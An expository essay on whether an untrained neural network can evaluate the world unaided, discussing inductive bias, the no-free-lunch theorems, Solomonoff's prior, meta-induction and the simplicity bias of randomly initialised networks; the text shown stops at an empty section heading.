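# Whether an untrained AI system can evaluate the world by itself, and what it must know before human input helps

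## The claim, its three parts and the basic terms

Before training, an AI system that learns is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, usually set at random. It has acquired no beliefs about the world and no sense that one state of the world is better than another. The question of whether such a learner could make progress alone is older than computers. One view is that an untrained system cannot evaluate the world by itself, because something must first supply both the assumptions it reasons from and the standard it judges by. On this view, even human help does nothing until the system knows enough to use it. How much human data and feedback AI systems need, and at what stage, depends partly on how far this view is right.

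A neural network, the type of function behind nearly all current AI, will produce an answer even when its adjustable values are set at random. For example, a tester could show it a photograph of a street where a child has run out from between parked cars into the path of a van, and label its two outputs "something is wrong" and "nothing is wrong". The network would multiply and add up the pixel values according to its random settings to produce two numbers, and the tester would read the larger one as the answer.

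Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, ran a similar test with photographs of dogs and cats. They passed the photographs through small untrained networks, redrawing the random values many times. In one design, a network most often put all or none of the photographs in the "dog" class. In another, which processed and pooled the numbers between layers differently, a network usually split the photographs evenly between the two classes.

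Such a reply is not a judgement about the street. Redrawing the network's random values may reverse it, and swapping the two labels certainly will, although the swap changes nothing inside the network. The labels are arbitrary until somebody trains the network, adjusting it so that its outputs track them.

Putting the question in words does not help. A language model is a network that gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) measured a small language model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens at the first checkpoint of its training. The entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, was 98.3% of the maximum, and the model treated all 71 test verbs alike. Its answer about the van would be close to a random draw from the vocabulary.

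An untrained network's output is close to random, but not completely random. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 2,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained transformer, the network design behind most language models, and recorded which token it ranked highest for each sequence. The most frequent winner ranked highest 58.5 times as often as chance would predict. Changing the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights, changed the winner. The effect was much weaker in one of the designs they tested. The distribution over tokens can still be nearly flat, because a token can win often by having a slightly higher probability across many inputs. The result is a fair argument against calling an untrained network a blank slate, but the preference is not an opinion about streets, since it changes with the random seed.

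### Three theses

The claim that such a system cannot judge the street runs together three theses, which need different arguments.

- The prediction thesis: data support no expectation about unseen cases without prior assumptions. However many street scenes a learner has stored, nothing follows about whether this van will stop unless the learner assumes something about how old cases bear on new ones. The "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory give this a precise form.
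- The standard thesis: better and worse must be supplied. A standard is whatever makes some states or actions count as better than others for a given system, and facts about the street do not contain one. The usual argument is a regress: to choose a standard because it is the better one, a system would already need a standard.
- The uptake thesis: human input is useless to a learner until the learner can interpret it. Shout "no!" at the untrained network and it receives some more numbers.

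None of these entails another, though the cases in which only one is true are far-fetched. Suppose past data logically determined the future, so that a forecaster needed no assumptions. It could foresee the collision exactly and still have no ground for ranking it below a near miss. If a person could set its ranking by turning a dial, as on a thermostat, the system would not have to interpret anything, and only the standard thesis would hold. Now suppose the dial remains and past data no longer determine the future, but whatever perceives goodness is drawn to it, as some philosophers have held. Nobody would have to supply a standard, but the system would still need assumptions to predict what the van will do next, so only the prediction thesis would hold.

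The uptake thesis applies to a visitor to Bulgaria who does not know that a shake of the head there can mean yes. The visitor has good expectations and firm wishes, but the host's answers are useless or misleading. Even if the expectations rested on no assumptions and the wishes arose unaided, which would make the other two theses false, the uptake thesis would still hold.

### Parameters, training and assumptions

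The adjustable values of a network are its parameters. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes a typical starting point: most of the parameters are random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Training means changing the parameters step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall short of what the designer wants. In the form that Banburski (2018), in *Class 11*, gives for a course at MIT, leaving out some details, each step is

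θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. The loss itself adds up terms ℓ(y, f(x)), one per example: x is the photograph, f(x) is the network's output, y is the answer that somebody has attached to the photograph, and ℓ measures the mismatch. Everything evaluative in the procedure sits in y and ℓ. Attach "nothing is wrong" to every collision and the same rule will train the network, just as efficiently, to pass collisions as fine.

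Researchers call systems that act as well as answer agents. An agent's policy is the rule, deterministic or probabilistic, that it uses to pick an action in each situation. Its reward is a number that its designers build it to increase. This number is an evaluative signal, which means information about how good an output, action or state is by some standard. A world model is a learner's predictions about what leads to what, including the effects of its own actions. If a child were in the path of a self-driving van, the van's world model would include the prediction that braking now stops it before it reaches the child, the reward would be higher for stopping in time than for arriving early, and the policy would be the rule that selects braking.

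A learner's assumptions can be described as its inductive bias or its prior. Given the numbers 1, 2, 4, one learner continues with 8 because the numbers double, and another continues with 7 because the gap grows by one each time. Both rules fit the data. Inductive bias is anything other than the data that makes a learner favour one generalisation over another. A prior is the set of probabilities a learner gives to the possibilities before it sees the data in question. For example, a learner might start with 0.9 on doubling and 0.1 on the other rule.

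A network with random parameters has a prior too, in a sense. *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers* (2024) uses a noisy version of gradient descent in which training amounts to using data to update a prior, and that prior comes from the distribution of the random starting values. Nobody chose it for its accuracy about streets. *Complexity and intelligence*, by a physicist, makes the same point by arguing that no single machine can learn every possible rule. A machine's architecture determines which rules it can easily learn, and examples select among those.

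Language models are trained in stages. The first, pretraining, is a large round of training to predict mostly human-written text. It produces a base model, which has not yet been trained on instructions, feedback or rewards. Later stages often use human feedback, meaning ratings, comparisons, corrections or demonstrations that people give to the learner. Before these later stages, a base model can already continue a story about the child and the van sensibly, with the driver horrified and a passer-by calling an ambulance, so whatever ability it has to evaluate events came from the pretraining text.

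### What a training signal contains

Training signals differ in kind, and treating them as alike causes much confusion about "learning from data". A target gives the learner the right answer to match, such as "something is wrong" for a particular photograph. A score grades what the learner did without revealing what it should have done. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 8,192 takes thirteen yes-or-no answers, so a one-token target can carry up to thirteen times as much information as a bare "right" or "wrong".

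Scores have the compensating advantage that an agent needs no language to receive them. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) needed a way to give an arbitrary agent a goal. Stating the goal in words would be simplest, but they thought it too strong to assume that agents in general understand language, and such an explanation fails even with a dog. They instead gave the agent a separate channel that carries only a number for how good its situation is. In their example, an agent might perceive "cold" with reward 0.0, "warm" with 1.0, "hot" with 0.3 and "roasting" with 0.0. The observation "warm" does not itself determine the reward of 1.0. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and that the most accurate picture would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that does the interpreting. They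 include the goal system in the environment for convenience.

The remaining kind of signal is a prediction checked against what happens next. The learner predicts the next frame of the street video, and the error is the difference between its prediction and the actual frame. No person has to mark anything, so this kind of learning looks most like learning unaided. But the error measures only the accuracy of the prediction, so a correctly predicted collision scores as well as a correctly predicted safe crossing. Pretraining on text doesn't fit neatly into this category, because the next token is both what comes next and a target that a human writer produced.

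### What "by itself" can mean

The phrase has at least four senses, and a system can be independent in one and dependent in another.

- Without human examples, so that the system has no demonstrations and no human-written text to copy. AlphaGo, the Go program that played Lee Sedol in 2016, was not independent in this sense: as Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, recount, its networks learned from expert games as well as from games against itself.
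- Without human feedback, so that nobody rates or corrects the system's attempts. AlphaProof comes close. It learns to prove theorems inside Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and Lean decides whether an attempt succeeds. (Its roughly eighty million practice statements came from automatic translation of mathematics into Lean's language, so human material is still in there.)
- Without a designer's objective, so that nobody has chosen what the training raises or lowers. AlphaProof fails here, because people decided that valid proofs were the thing to reward.
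- Without any built-in assumption, so that no architecture, learning rule or starting distribution favours one generalisation over another. It is hard to say what such a system would even be. With no learning rule it could not change in response to data at all.

People who argue about whether machines can learn by themselves often have different items on this list in mind. A program that masters a game without studying human games is strong evidence that a machine can learn a game without human examples or feedback, but not that it can do so without a human-supplied objective or built-in assumptions.

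### Meno's paradox and Turing's child machine

The oldest version of the problem is in Plato's *Meno*. Socrates admits that he does not know what virtue is but proposes to inquire into it anyway. Meno asks how he will search for something when he knows nothing about what it is and, if he finds it, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?" (W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation). Socrates turns this into a dilemma: nobody can inquire into what they know, because they already know it, or into what they do not know, because they do not know what to look for.

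Plato has Socrates answer that the soul learned everything before birth, and that inquiry is recollection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno*, the dilemma offers a false choice between complete knowledge and pure ignorance, and recollection, which later in the dialogue is something more like innate ideas, provides a state between the two. That reply depends on the learner not being a blank. According to *Meno's Paradox in Context* (2014), when Socrates uses the phrase "not knowing at all" earlier in the dialogue, he does not mean a mental blank. An untrained network is much closer to a blank than Socrates or Meno, so the paradox is a harder problem for it than for them.

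*Flood and Harvest* (2026), a paper on machine-generated mathematics, identifies learning theory's counterpart to recollection as the assumption that the truth lies somewhere in a known list of hypotheses. With such a list, a learner can reach a point after which it produces only correct answers, without ever being able to know that it has reached it. So the answer to Meno's second question is that recognition is not always necessary. Without some such list, the paradox stands, which is the prediction thesis in Meno's terms.

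The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the paradox to argue that discovery needs tacit knowledge, which the knower cannot state. Simon (1976), in *Discussion*, replied that Polanyi wrongly assumed there is no problem if you know what you are looking for. As Chuma and colleagues summarise the reply, a problem is well posed once there is a test for any proposed solution and a generator that produces candidates. For example, mathematicians can state what would settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, without knowing whether it is true.

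AlphaProof roughly implements Simon's reply, and it works. But the reply assumes that a test already exists, so it doesn't challenge the standard thesis. Chuma and colleagues ask who decides which problems get a test. Similarly, *Flood and Harvest* proves that, in its model, a perfect checker of validity gives no information about which valid statements are worth having. That information has to come from examples of what people have valued.

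The idea of starting with an untrained machine and teaching it comes from Alan Turing. His earlier report *Intelligent Machinery* compared the infant cortex to an "unorganised machine" that becomes organised through education. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested programming a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He presumed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He did not expect the first child machine to be good, so the experimenter would try one design after another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, so even a machine that starts with little built in is judged by a standard from outside it.

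In Turing's account of reward and punishment, the builder arranges the machine so that whatever shortly preceded a punishment becomes less likely to recur, and whatever led up to a reward becomes more likely to recur. The machine does not have to understand the signal or know that there is a teacher. This counts against the uptake thesis in its unqualified form, because human input changes the machine's behaviour without the machine interpreting it.

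Rewards and punishments convey little information. Turing wrote that they "can at best be a part of the teaching process", because if the teacher has no other channel, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows to learn it. Turing therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels, through which the teacher could give orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one, and so need far fewer rewards.

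The uptake thesis also applies to those channels. Turing imagines a teacher saying "Do your homework now." The machine stores the fact that the teacher said this, combines it with another stored proposition, "Everything that teacher says is true", and derives the imperative, which it is built to act on. Without that proposition, the machine would only have a fact about what the teacher said. Turing left open how much of this a builder should put in at the start. He thought one might make the child machine as simple as possible or give it a complete system of logical inference.

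## Why data without prior assumptions teach nothing

Turing's pupil needed an extra premise to get from what its teacher said to what it should do. A learner also needs an extra premise to predict from stored street scenes how the next van will behave. It could assume, for example, that vans will keep behaving as they have, but its records do not contain that assumption.

The philosopher David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what could justify such a premise. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) presents his argument as a dilemma. Logic cannot justify the premise, because there is no contradiction in supposing that vans will behave differently tomorrow. Justifying it from experience is circular, because anyone who argues that the premise will keep holding because it has held so far is already using it. The same circular reasoning would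 support expecting the future to reverse the past, since someone with that policy can admit that it has always failed and conclude from this that it is about to succeed.

Hume thought that people generalize from past cases out of habit, whether or not doing so is justified. They can usually ignore the question of how to generalize, but an untrained system has only the habits its construction gives it, so its builder has to answer that question or leave the answer to chance.

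### Three ways to be indifferent about emeralds

A natural suggestion is that a learner with no information should treat all the possibilities alike. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, uses two emeralds to show how little this settles. Each emerald is green (G) or blue (B), so there are four possible sequences, and the learner starts with a prior over them. After seeing a green emerald it discards BG and BB and rescales what remains:

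P(second green | first green) = P(GG) / (P(GG) + P(GB))

The prior therefore fixes the learner's answer before it has seen anything. Neth compares three priors.

| Prior | GG | GB | BG | BB | Chance of a second green after a first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Frequency | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Grue | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The uniform prior gives every sequence the same probability. It treats the colours as separate tosses of a fair coin, so the first emerald's colour gives no information about the second's. The frequency prior gives the same probability to each possible number of green emeralds (none, one or two) and splits the probability of exactly one between GB and BG. GG is therefore more probable than GB, so seeing one green emerald makes another more likely.

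The grue prior uses a word that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. In Neth's version, an emerald is grue if it is green and observed first, or blue and observed second. It is bleen if it is blue and observed first, or green and observed second. A learner that gives the same probability to each possible number of grue emeralds favours GB (both grue) and BG (both bleen), so seeing a green emerald first makes it expect a blue one next. In terms of grue, the learner does learn from experience, since one grue emerald raises its probability for a second from 1/2 to 2/3. Grue seems artificial because its definition mentions when an emerald is observed, but green would seem artificial for the same reason to people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen". They would define green as "grue and observed first, or bleen and observed second".

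More data does not always help. Neth points out that with 100 emeralds and a uniform prior, seeing 99 green ones leaves the chance that the last is green at 1/2. By contrast, under the frequency prior, the chance that the next emerald is green after g greens out of n is (g + 1)/(n + 2), or 100/101 after 99 greens in a row.

With the grue prior, the prediction for the hundredth emerald depends on where the definition of "grue" changes colour. If "grue" means green for the first 99 emeralds and blue for the hundredth, then all 99 green emeralds seen so far were grue. The learner gives probability 100/101 to another grue emerald, which would be blue, and only 1/101 to a green one. If the change comes right after the first emerald, as it does when Neth extends the definition to three, the learner has seen one grue emerald and 98 bleen ones. It then gives 99/101 to another bleen emerald, which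 would be green. An odd concept therefore does harm mainly when its switch is still ahead, because all observations before the switch fit green and grue equally well.

Neth considers excluding the grue prior by requiring exchangeability, which means that the probability of a sequence depends only on how many emeralds of each colour it contains, not on their order. With three or more emeralds, the grue prior breaks this rule. But a grue-speaker can demand exchangeability for grue and bleen instead, and then the frequency prior breaks the rule. One could insist that the emeralds are a random sample whose colours do not depend on when anybody looks at them. That is a good reason to reject the grue prior, but it is also an assumption about emeralds. Exchangeability has a drawback even for people who speak of green and blue, because it ignores order. However long the pattern GBGBGB continues,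 the frequency prior keeps the chance of green on the next draw close to 1/2.

### Learning, not learning and learning in reverse

A learner's first prediction does not reveal which kind of prior it has. Take an urn of ten balls, each red or white, from which somebody draws without putting any back. Three learners all give a probability of 1/2 that the first ball is red. The first three balls are red, and their predictions for the fourth come apart:

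- The learner who believed that the urn held exactly five balls of each colour now says 2/7, because two of the seven remaining balls are red.
- The learner who believed that somebody had tossed a fair coin for each ball still says 1/2, and always will.
- The learner who believed that somebody had picked a chance of red at random between 0 and 1, and used it for every ball, says 4/5.

The prior is therefore the set of probabilities assigned to all 1,024 possible sequences of ten draws, not the number 1/2. It determines in advance how the learner will respond to each sequence.

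Learning in reverse is sometimes correct. If the urn does hold five of each, 2/7 is exactly right and 4/5 is wrong. But if the urn holds six red balls, the learner who was sure of five will be certain after five red draws that the rest are white. If the sixth draw is also red, that learner has no rule for what to believe next, because it gave that sequence a probability of zero. Which of the three learners reasons well depends on how somebody filled the urn, and the three red balls are compatible with all three learners' assumptions about that.

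### Learners that rule nothing out

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner can never go beyond its examples if it starts with every hypothesis open, assigns them no probabilities, and only eliminates those the data contradict. Suppose it has to label street scenes "something is wrong" or "nothing is wrong". It starts with every possible way of labelling all the scenes and rules out each one that contradicts an example.

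The learner then sees a new scene. Every labelling that fits the earlier examples and marks this scene "wrong" has a counterpart that marks it "not wrong" and is otherwise identical. The counterpart fits the examples equally well, so the remaining labellings split evenly on every scene the learner has not seen, however many examples it has had. To reach a verdict, the learner would have to exclude some labellings at the start or rank some above others. Mitchell later defined inductive bias along these lines, as the assumptions that would make a learner's predictions follow logically from the data.

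A learner can't label each new scene by the old scene it most resembles unless it already assumes which resemblances matter. This follows from the ugly duckling theorem, which Satosi Watanabe published in 1969. Two swans, A and B, and a duckling, C, can form eight different classes, from the empty class to the class of all three. Two birds agree on a class if both are in it or both are out of it. The swans agree on four classes: the empty one, {C}, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. Swan A and the duckling also agree on four: the empty one, {B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}. With n objects, any two agree on exactly half of the 2ⁿ classes. The swans are more similar to each other than to the duckling only if the learner already gives a class like "white birds" more weight than a class like "A or C".

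### The no-free-lunch theorem

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gives the best-known version of this point, a result about average performance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal. Three yes-or-no features (temperature, colour and smell) make eight possible bowls. Each is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possibilities for which bowls are tasty. A learner tastes six of the bowls and predicts the other two. Whatever it finds, four possibilities remain. Here are the errors of two learners, one that predicts "not tasty" for both remaining bowls and one that predicts "tasty" for the first and "not tasty" for the second.

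| Truth about the last two bowls | Errors of "not, not" | Errors of "tasty, not" |
|---|---|---|
| not, not | 0 | 1 |
| not, tasty | 1 | 2 |
| tasty, not | 1 | 0 |
| tasty, tasty | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 out of 2 | 1 out of 2 |

Any other pair of predictions puts the same values in the column in a different order. This is true whichever six bowls the learner tastes and however they taste, so every learner's error on the untasted bowls averages 1/2 over all 256 possible truths.

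The theorem itself allows labels to involve chance. Take a finite set of possible instances with labels 0 and 1, and let p(x) be the chance that instance x has label 1. An algorithm A receives a sample S of labelled instances, fewer than there are in the whole set, and outputs a classifier A(S). Let L(A(S)) be the probability that this classifier mislabels a new instance that does not occur in S. Then for every algorithm, every sample size and every distribution over the instances,

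E[L(A(S))] = 1/2

provided that the values p(x) are independent of one another and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average E runs over those values and over the samples. The proof is short. Once A has seen S, it has committed itself to a label for x. If x is not in S, the sample carries no information about p(x), and the average of p(x) is 1/2, so either label is wrong half the time. It makes no difference how A arrived at its choice.

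The no-free-lunch result also applies to methods for choosing between learning methods. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data and picks the learning method that best predicts it. Anti-cross-validation picks the method that predicts it worst. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two scientists who have the same favourite learning methods, but one chooses between them by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation. The scientist who uses anti-cross-validation does better in as many possible worlds as the one who uses cross-validation, when each world is weighted by the size of the win.

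The result depends on how one counts errors. The version above counts each prediction as right or wrong. Wolpert recognised early on that if the penalty is instead the squared distance from the truth, some algorithms are better than others before any data arrive. For example, predicting 1/2 every time incurs a penalty of 1/4 per case, while always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 incurs an average penalty of 1/2. But this advantage comes from predicting the midpoint, and the data contribute nothing to it.

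### What averaging over all worlds assumes

The obvious objection, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald press hard, is that the theorem assumes every possible truth is equally likely, and nobody has shown that this holds in the world. A uniform distribution over labellings is itself a drastic assumption, because it makes the labels of unseen cases independent of everything the learner has seen. Read as a description of the world, the theorem amounts to saying that no learning method works in a universe where learning is impossible.

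*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) shows how few patterns data would contain if all strings of n bits were equally likely. The chance that a program at least k bits shorter than the string could produce it would be at most 2^(1−k), which is less than one in a million when k is 21. A learner that relies on regularities would find almost none. The paper concludes that the no free lunch theorem may not restrict machine learning in practice.

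Wolpert's first answer is that no algorithm comes out ahead even if we average over all the non-uniform distributions as well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald rightly reply that this repeats the unjustified averaging one level up. His second answer is better. He says that the uniform distribution is a tool for comparing algorithms, and that using it in the theorems doesn't imply we should believe in it. We can learn that the world is not uniform and still not know which algorithm suits it.

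The prediction thesis uses the uniform distribution only as a tool for averaging and doesn't assume that all labellings are equally likely. If an algorithm's average error over all labellings is 1/2, its error is at least 1/2 on some labelling, and a rival that always outputs that labelling makes no errors there. This holds however likely the labelling is. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a conclusion of this kind, that no data-only algorithm does well in every situation where some data-only algorithm does well. Mitchell's argument doesn't assume a uniform distribution either, since it concerns which possibilities the examples leave open, not how probable each one is.

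What Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject is the further step to "all algorithms are equally unjustified". Many standard methods take two inputs, data and a model, where the model is a list of candidate rules. The simplest method picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on n examples. If the list F is finite, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most

√(ln|F| / 2n)

With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 examples, the gap is below 0.02. A method that picked the rule with the most errors would end up just as close to the worst rule on the list, so it is odd to call the two equally justified. (In neural networks the line between method and model is blurrier, because the training procedure itself favours some of the rules that fit.)

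This guarantee is only as useful as the list of candidate rules. If every candidate is wrong half the time, the learner will reliably find a rule that is wrong half the time. The guarantee also requires that old and new cases come independently from the same source, which is a modest version of the premise Hume asked about. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same point. They follow philosophers who hold that each inference rests on its own local assumptions and that there is no single principle that nature is uniform. This view describes how people reason more realistically, but each local assumption needs support from an earlier inference with its own assumptions, and tracing them back soon leads to questions outside machine learning.

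### Solomonoff's prior and Neth's dilemma

Perhaps one prior could be broad enough to serve everywhere. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed giving a higher probability to data that shorter programs can produce. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. The prior weight of a string b of zeros and ones is

λ_U(b) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ))

where the sum runs over the minimal programs ρ that make U print something beginning with b, and ℓ(ρ) is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) takes this as a demonstration that general learning is possible for a learner that assumes only that its environment has some structure, without saying which. Wolpert's response to arguments of this type is that a preference for short programs is a particular prior, so they are consistent with his theorem.

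The Solomonoff prior would still be remarkable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) explains that if a computable process generates the data, the prior's predictions almost surely converge on the best possible ones. The first of two well-known problems is that the length of a program depends on the computer U that runs it. In an ordinary programming language, it takes less code to print zeros forever than to print ten zeros and then ones. In a language with suitably strange basic operations, it takes more, so a learner using that language could see ten zeros and expect a one, which is the grue problem again. Defenders reply that switching computers changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed constant, so all such learners almost surely agree in the long run. This doesn't settle what to predict about the next emerald, but Neth grants the reply for the sake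 of argument.

The other problem is that nobody can use the prior, because no program can calculate λ_U. Defenders point to approximations, such as ones that stop searching for shorter programs after a fixed time.

Neth's dilemma is that the two replies undermine each other. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives probability zero to some sequence that a computer could generate. His method builds such a sequence by choosing, at each step, the bit that the prior makes less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. With the frequency prior, suppose the first bit is 0. The prior then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the second bit is 1. The two bits are now equally likely, so the third is 0. The prior then gives 1 a probability of 2/5, so the fourth bit is 1. The result is 010101…, the same alternating pattern on which the frequency prior failed in the emerald example. A more sophisticated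 computable prior would learn that pattern but fail on a different one.

Two approximations to Solomonoff's prior can rule out different sequences, and then they are not guaranteed ever to agree. They may even move towards maximal disagreement while seeing the same data. If defenders of the prior require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, they exclude some computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was meant to avoid. So they must choose between guaranteed convergence and a learner that somebody could build. They could reply that the agent's real prior is the uncomputable one and the approximations only describe it. Neth doubts that a physical agent could have such a prior, and it is hard to see how a network with finitely many parameters could.

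Some generality is still possible. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* considers learners that predict sequences of bits and shows that whenever some computable learner can master a class of patterns, a computable Bayesian learner can master it too. But such Bayesian learners cannot, in general, become highly confident in their predictions, however much data they see, and they cannot always use priors that incorporate everything relevant they know.

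### Following whatever has worked

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz tries to justify induction without choosing a prior. Schurz argues that a certain way of using induction is the best available, but gives up on showing that induction will succeed. This approach, called meta-induction, bases predictions on the track records of a pool of forecasting methods. *A Meta-Inductive Approach to Hume's Problem of Induction* quotes Schurz's description of the simplest version, which copies whichever method is currently doing best. A hostile environment could make each method fail as soon as it takes the lead, so more refined versions average the methods' predictions, giving more weight to methods that have done well.

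If a learner uses a weighted average of m methods' predictions over n rounds, the right weights guarantee that its average penalty exceeds the best method's by at most √(ln m / 2n). The penalty must be of a suitable kind, such as squared error, and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The formula is the same as before, but here it holds for every possible sequence of events, even if new cases don't resemble old ones. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, the difference is at most 0.034. Schurz then observes that inductive methods have so far beaten the alternatives, so a meta-inductivist should follow them. This argument is not circular, because the guarantee is purely mathematical.

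Wolpert objected that Schurz was covertly favouring the frequency prior. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, denies this, saying that meta-induction is not tied to any prior distribution. That is true of its guarantee to keep up with the best forecaster. The guarantee is consistent with Wolpert's theorem because matching the best forecaster gains little in a patternless world.

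The guarantee's weak point is its dependence on the pool of forecasting methods. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that still holds when new methods keep joining the pool. An untrained system has a more basic difficulty, because it has no methods to compare until something supplies them. If none of those methods can pick up the pattern in the data, the system could predict poorly forever and the guarantee would still hold. The methods need not be chosen well, though, because a pool of a million would raise the maximum shortfall over 1,000 rounds only to about 0.083, and one good method among them would be enough.

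### How much bias, and whose

Some philosophers would say that the search for the right prior is misguided. On the subjectivist view, as Neth describes it, different forms of exchangeability express different judgements about how to learn from experience, and nothing objective decides between them. A learner can assume exchangeability, give every sequence a positive probability, and still have the uniform prior. Such a learner would treat a million green emeralds as a million coin tosses. Most people will feel that this is a mistake, but it breaks no rule of logic or probability, and the learner cannot correct it by observing the emeralds, because its prior determines what it infers from them.

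So a learner needs some bias to get beyond its data, and no argument so far shows that any particular bias is right. This supports the claim about untrained systems less than it may seem to, because the bias can be slight and need not come from a person who understands the world. A learner might assume only that one of a million methods will do well. The theorems apply whether the bias came from a designer, evolution or an accident of construction, and a bias from any of these sources could happen to give correct predictions about the emeralds.

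## What an untrained network assumes, and what prediction alone adds

Neural networks have a useful bias that comes almost by accident from how they are built. Even when its parameters are drawn at random, a network is more likely to follow some rules than others, because many settings of the parameters produce the same rule, and some rules have vastly more settings than others.

### Counting the rules

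A network with two yes-or-no inputs is small enough to check by hand. Let the inputs be "a child is in the road" and "the van is moving", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The network multiplies each input by a random weight, adds the results and answers "something is wrong" if the total is above zero. There are four possible scenes and so 2⁴ = 16 rules for answering. If both weights are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, the rules have these probabilities:

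| When the network answers "something is wrong" | Probability |
|---|---|
| Never | 1/4 |
| Child in the road, van moving, or both | 1/4 |
| Child in the road | 1/8 |
| Van moving | 1/8 |
| Child in the road and van not moving | 1/8 |
| Van moving and no child in the road | 1/8 |
| Any of the other ten rules | 0 |

The sensible rule, which is to warn only when a child is in the road and the van is moving, is among the other ten. It would need two weights that are each zero or less but add up to more than zero. No amount of data could teach this network that rule, although adding one adjustable constant to the total would let it learn the rule.

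Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that, for networks of this type with any number n of inputs, the number of scenes that get a "yes" is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Their proof draws the sizes of the weights first and the signs second, and shows that each of the 2ⁿ ways of assigning signs gives a different number of yeses. Only one rule gives no yeses, so it has the entire probability of that count, while the probability of a count near half is divided among many rules. With seven inputs, the rule that gives no yeses has a probability of 1/128, compared with 1/2¹²⁸ if all 2¹²⁸ conceivable rules were equally likely.

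Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, counted how often a network with random parameters produced each rule. The network had seven inputs and two middle layers of 40 units, and it could express almost all of those 2¹²⁸ rules (about 3 × 10³⁸). They drew its parameters up to ten billion times, and some rules came up repeatedly. If all the rules were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. The frequencies fit a formula in which the r-th most common rule has probability 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), which gives the most common rule about 1.1% of all draws and the tenth most common about 0.11%. If the formula holds for the rules too rare to observe, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

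The common rules were simple, meaning that the list of a rule's 128 answers had repeating patterns that let a compression program shorten it. Researchers call this tendency toward simple rules simplicity bias. It fits the behaviour of the untrained networks that put every photograph in the "dog" class, since giving the same answer to everything is about as simple as a rule can be.

### A built-in Occam's razor

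A random network is more likely to compute any particular simple rule than any particular complex one, but there are far more complex rules. The number of rules whose shortest description takes K bits grows roughly as 2^K. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) reports that the probability of an individual rule falls roughly as 2^(−K). These two effects cancel, so the network's rule is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. The Solomonoff prior also halves a program's weight with each extra bit, so the untrained network has something like a crude version of that prior, limited to the rules it can express.

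A small change in the exponent would break the cancellation. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), all the rules at complexity 110 together would be about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as likely as all those at complexity 10.

To test whether this bias explains successful learning, Mingard and colleagues varied its strength. They used networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function, because larger random starting weights weaken the simplicity bias of such networks. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks among them uniformly does no better than chance on the test half. When the target rule was simple, networks with small starting weights did well, and networks with starting weights eight times as large did much worse.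 Both kinds did badly on very complex rules.

Even in the networks with large starting weights, the simplest rules were each about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average rule, but complex rules outnumber simple ones by an even larger factor.

Large starting weights could also have harmed learning in some other way, such as by making training less stable. As evidence against this, Mingard and colleagues combined the frequencies from random sampling with the training data and could predict fairly well which rules the trained networks would reach. They found the same pattern with handwritten digits and small colour photographs, though those networks were too large for the full calculation.

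### Where the bias comes from

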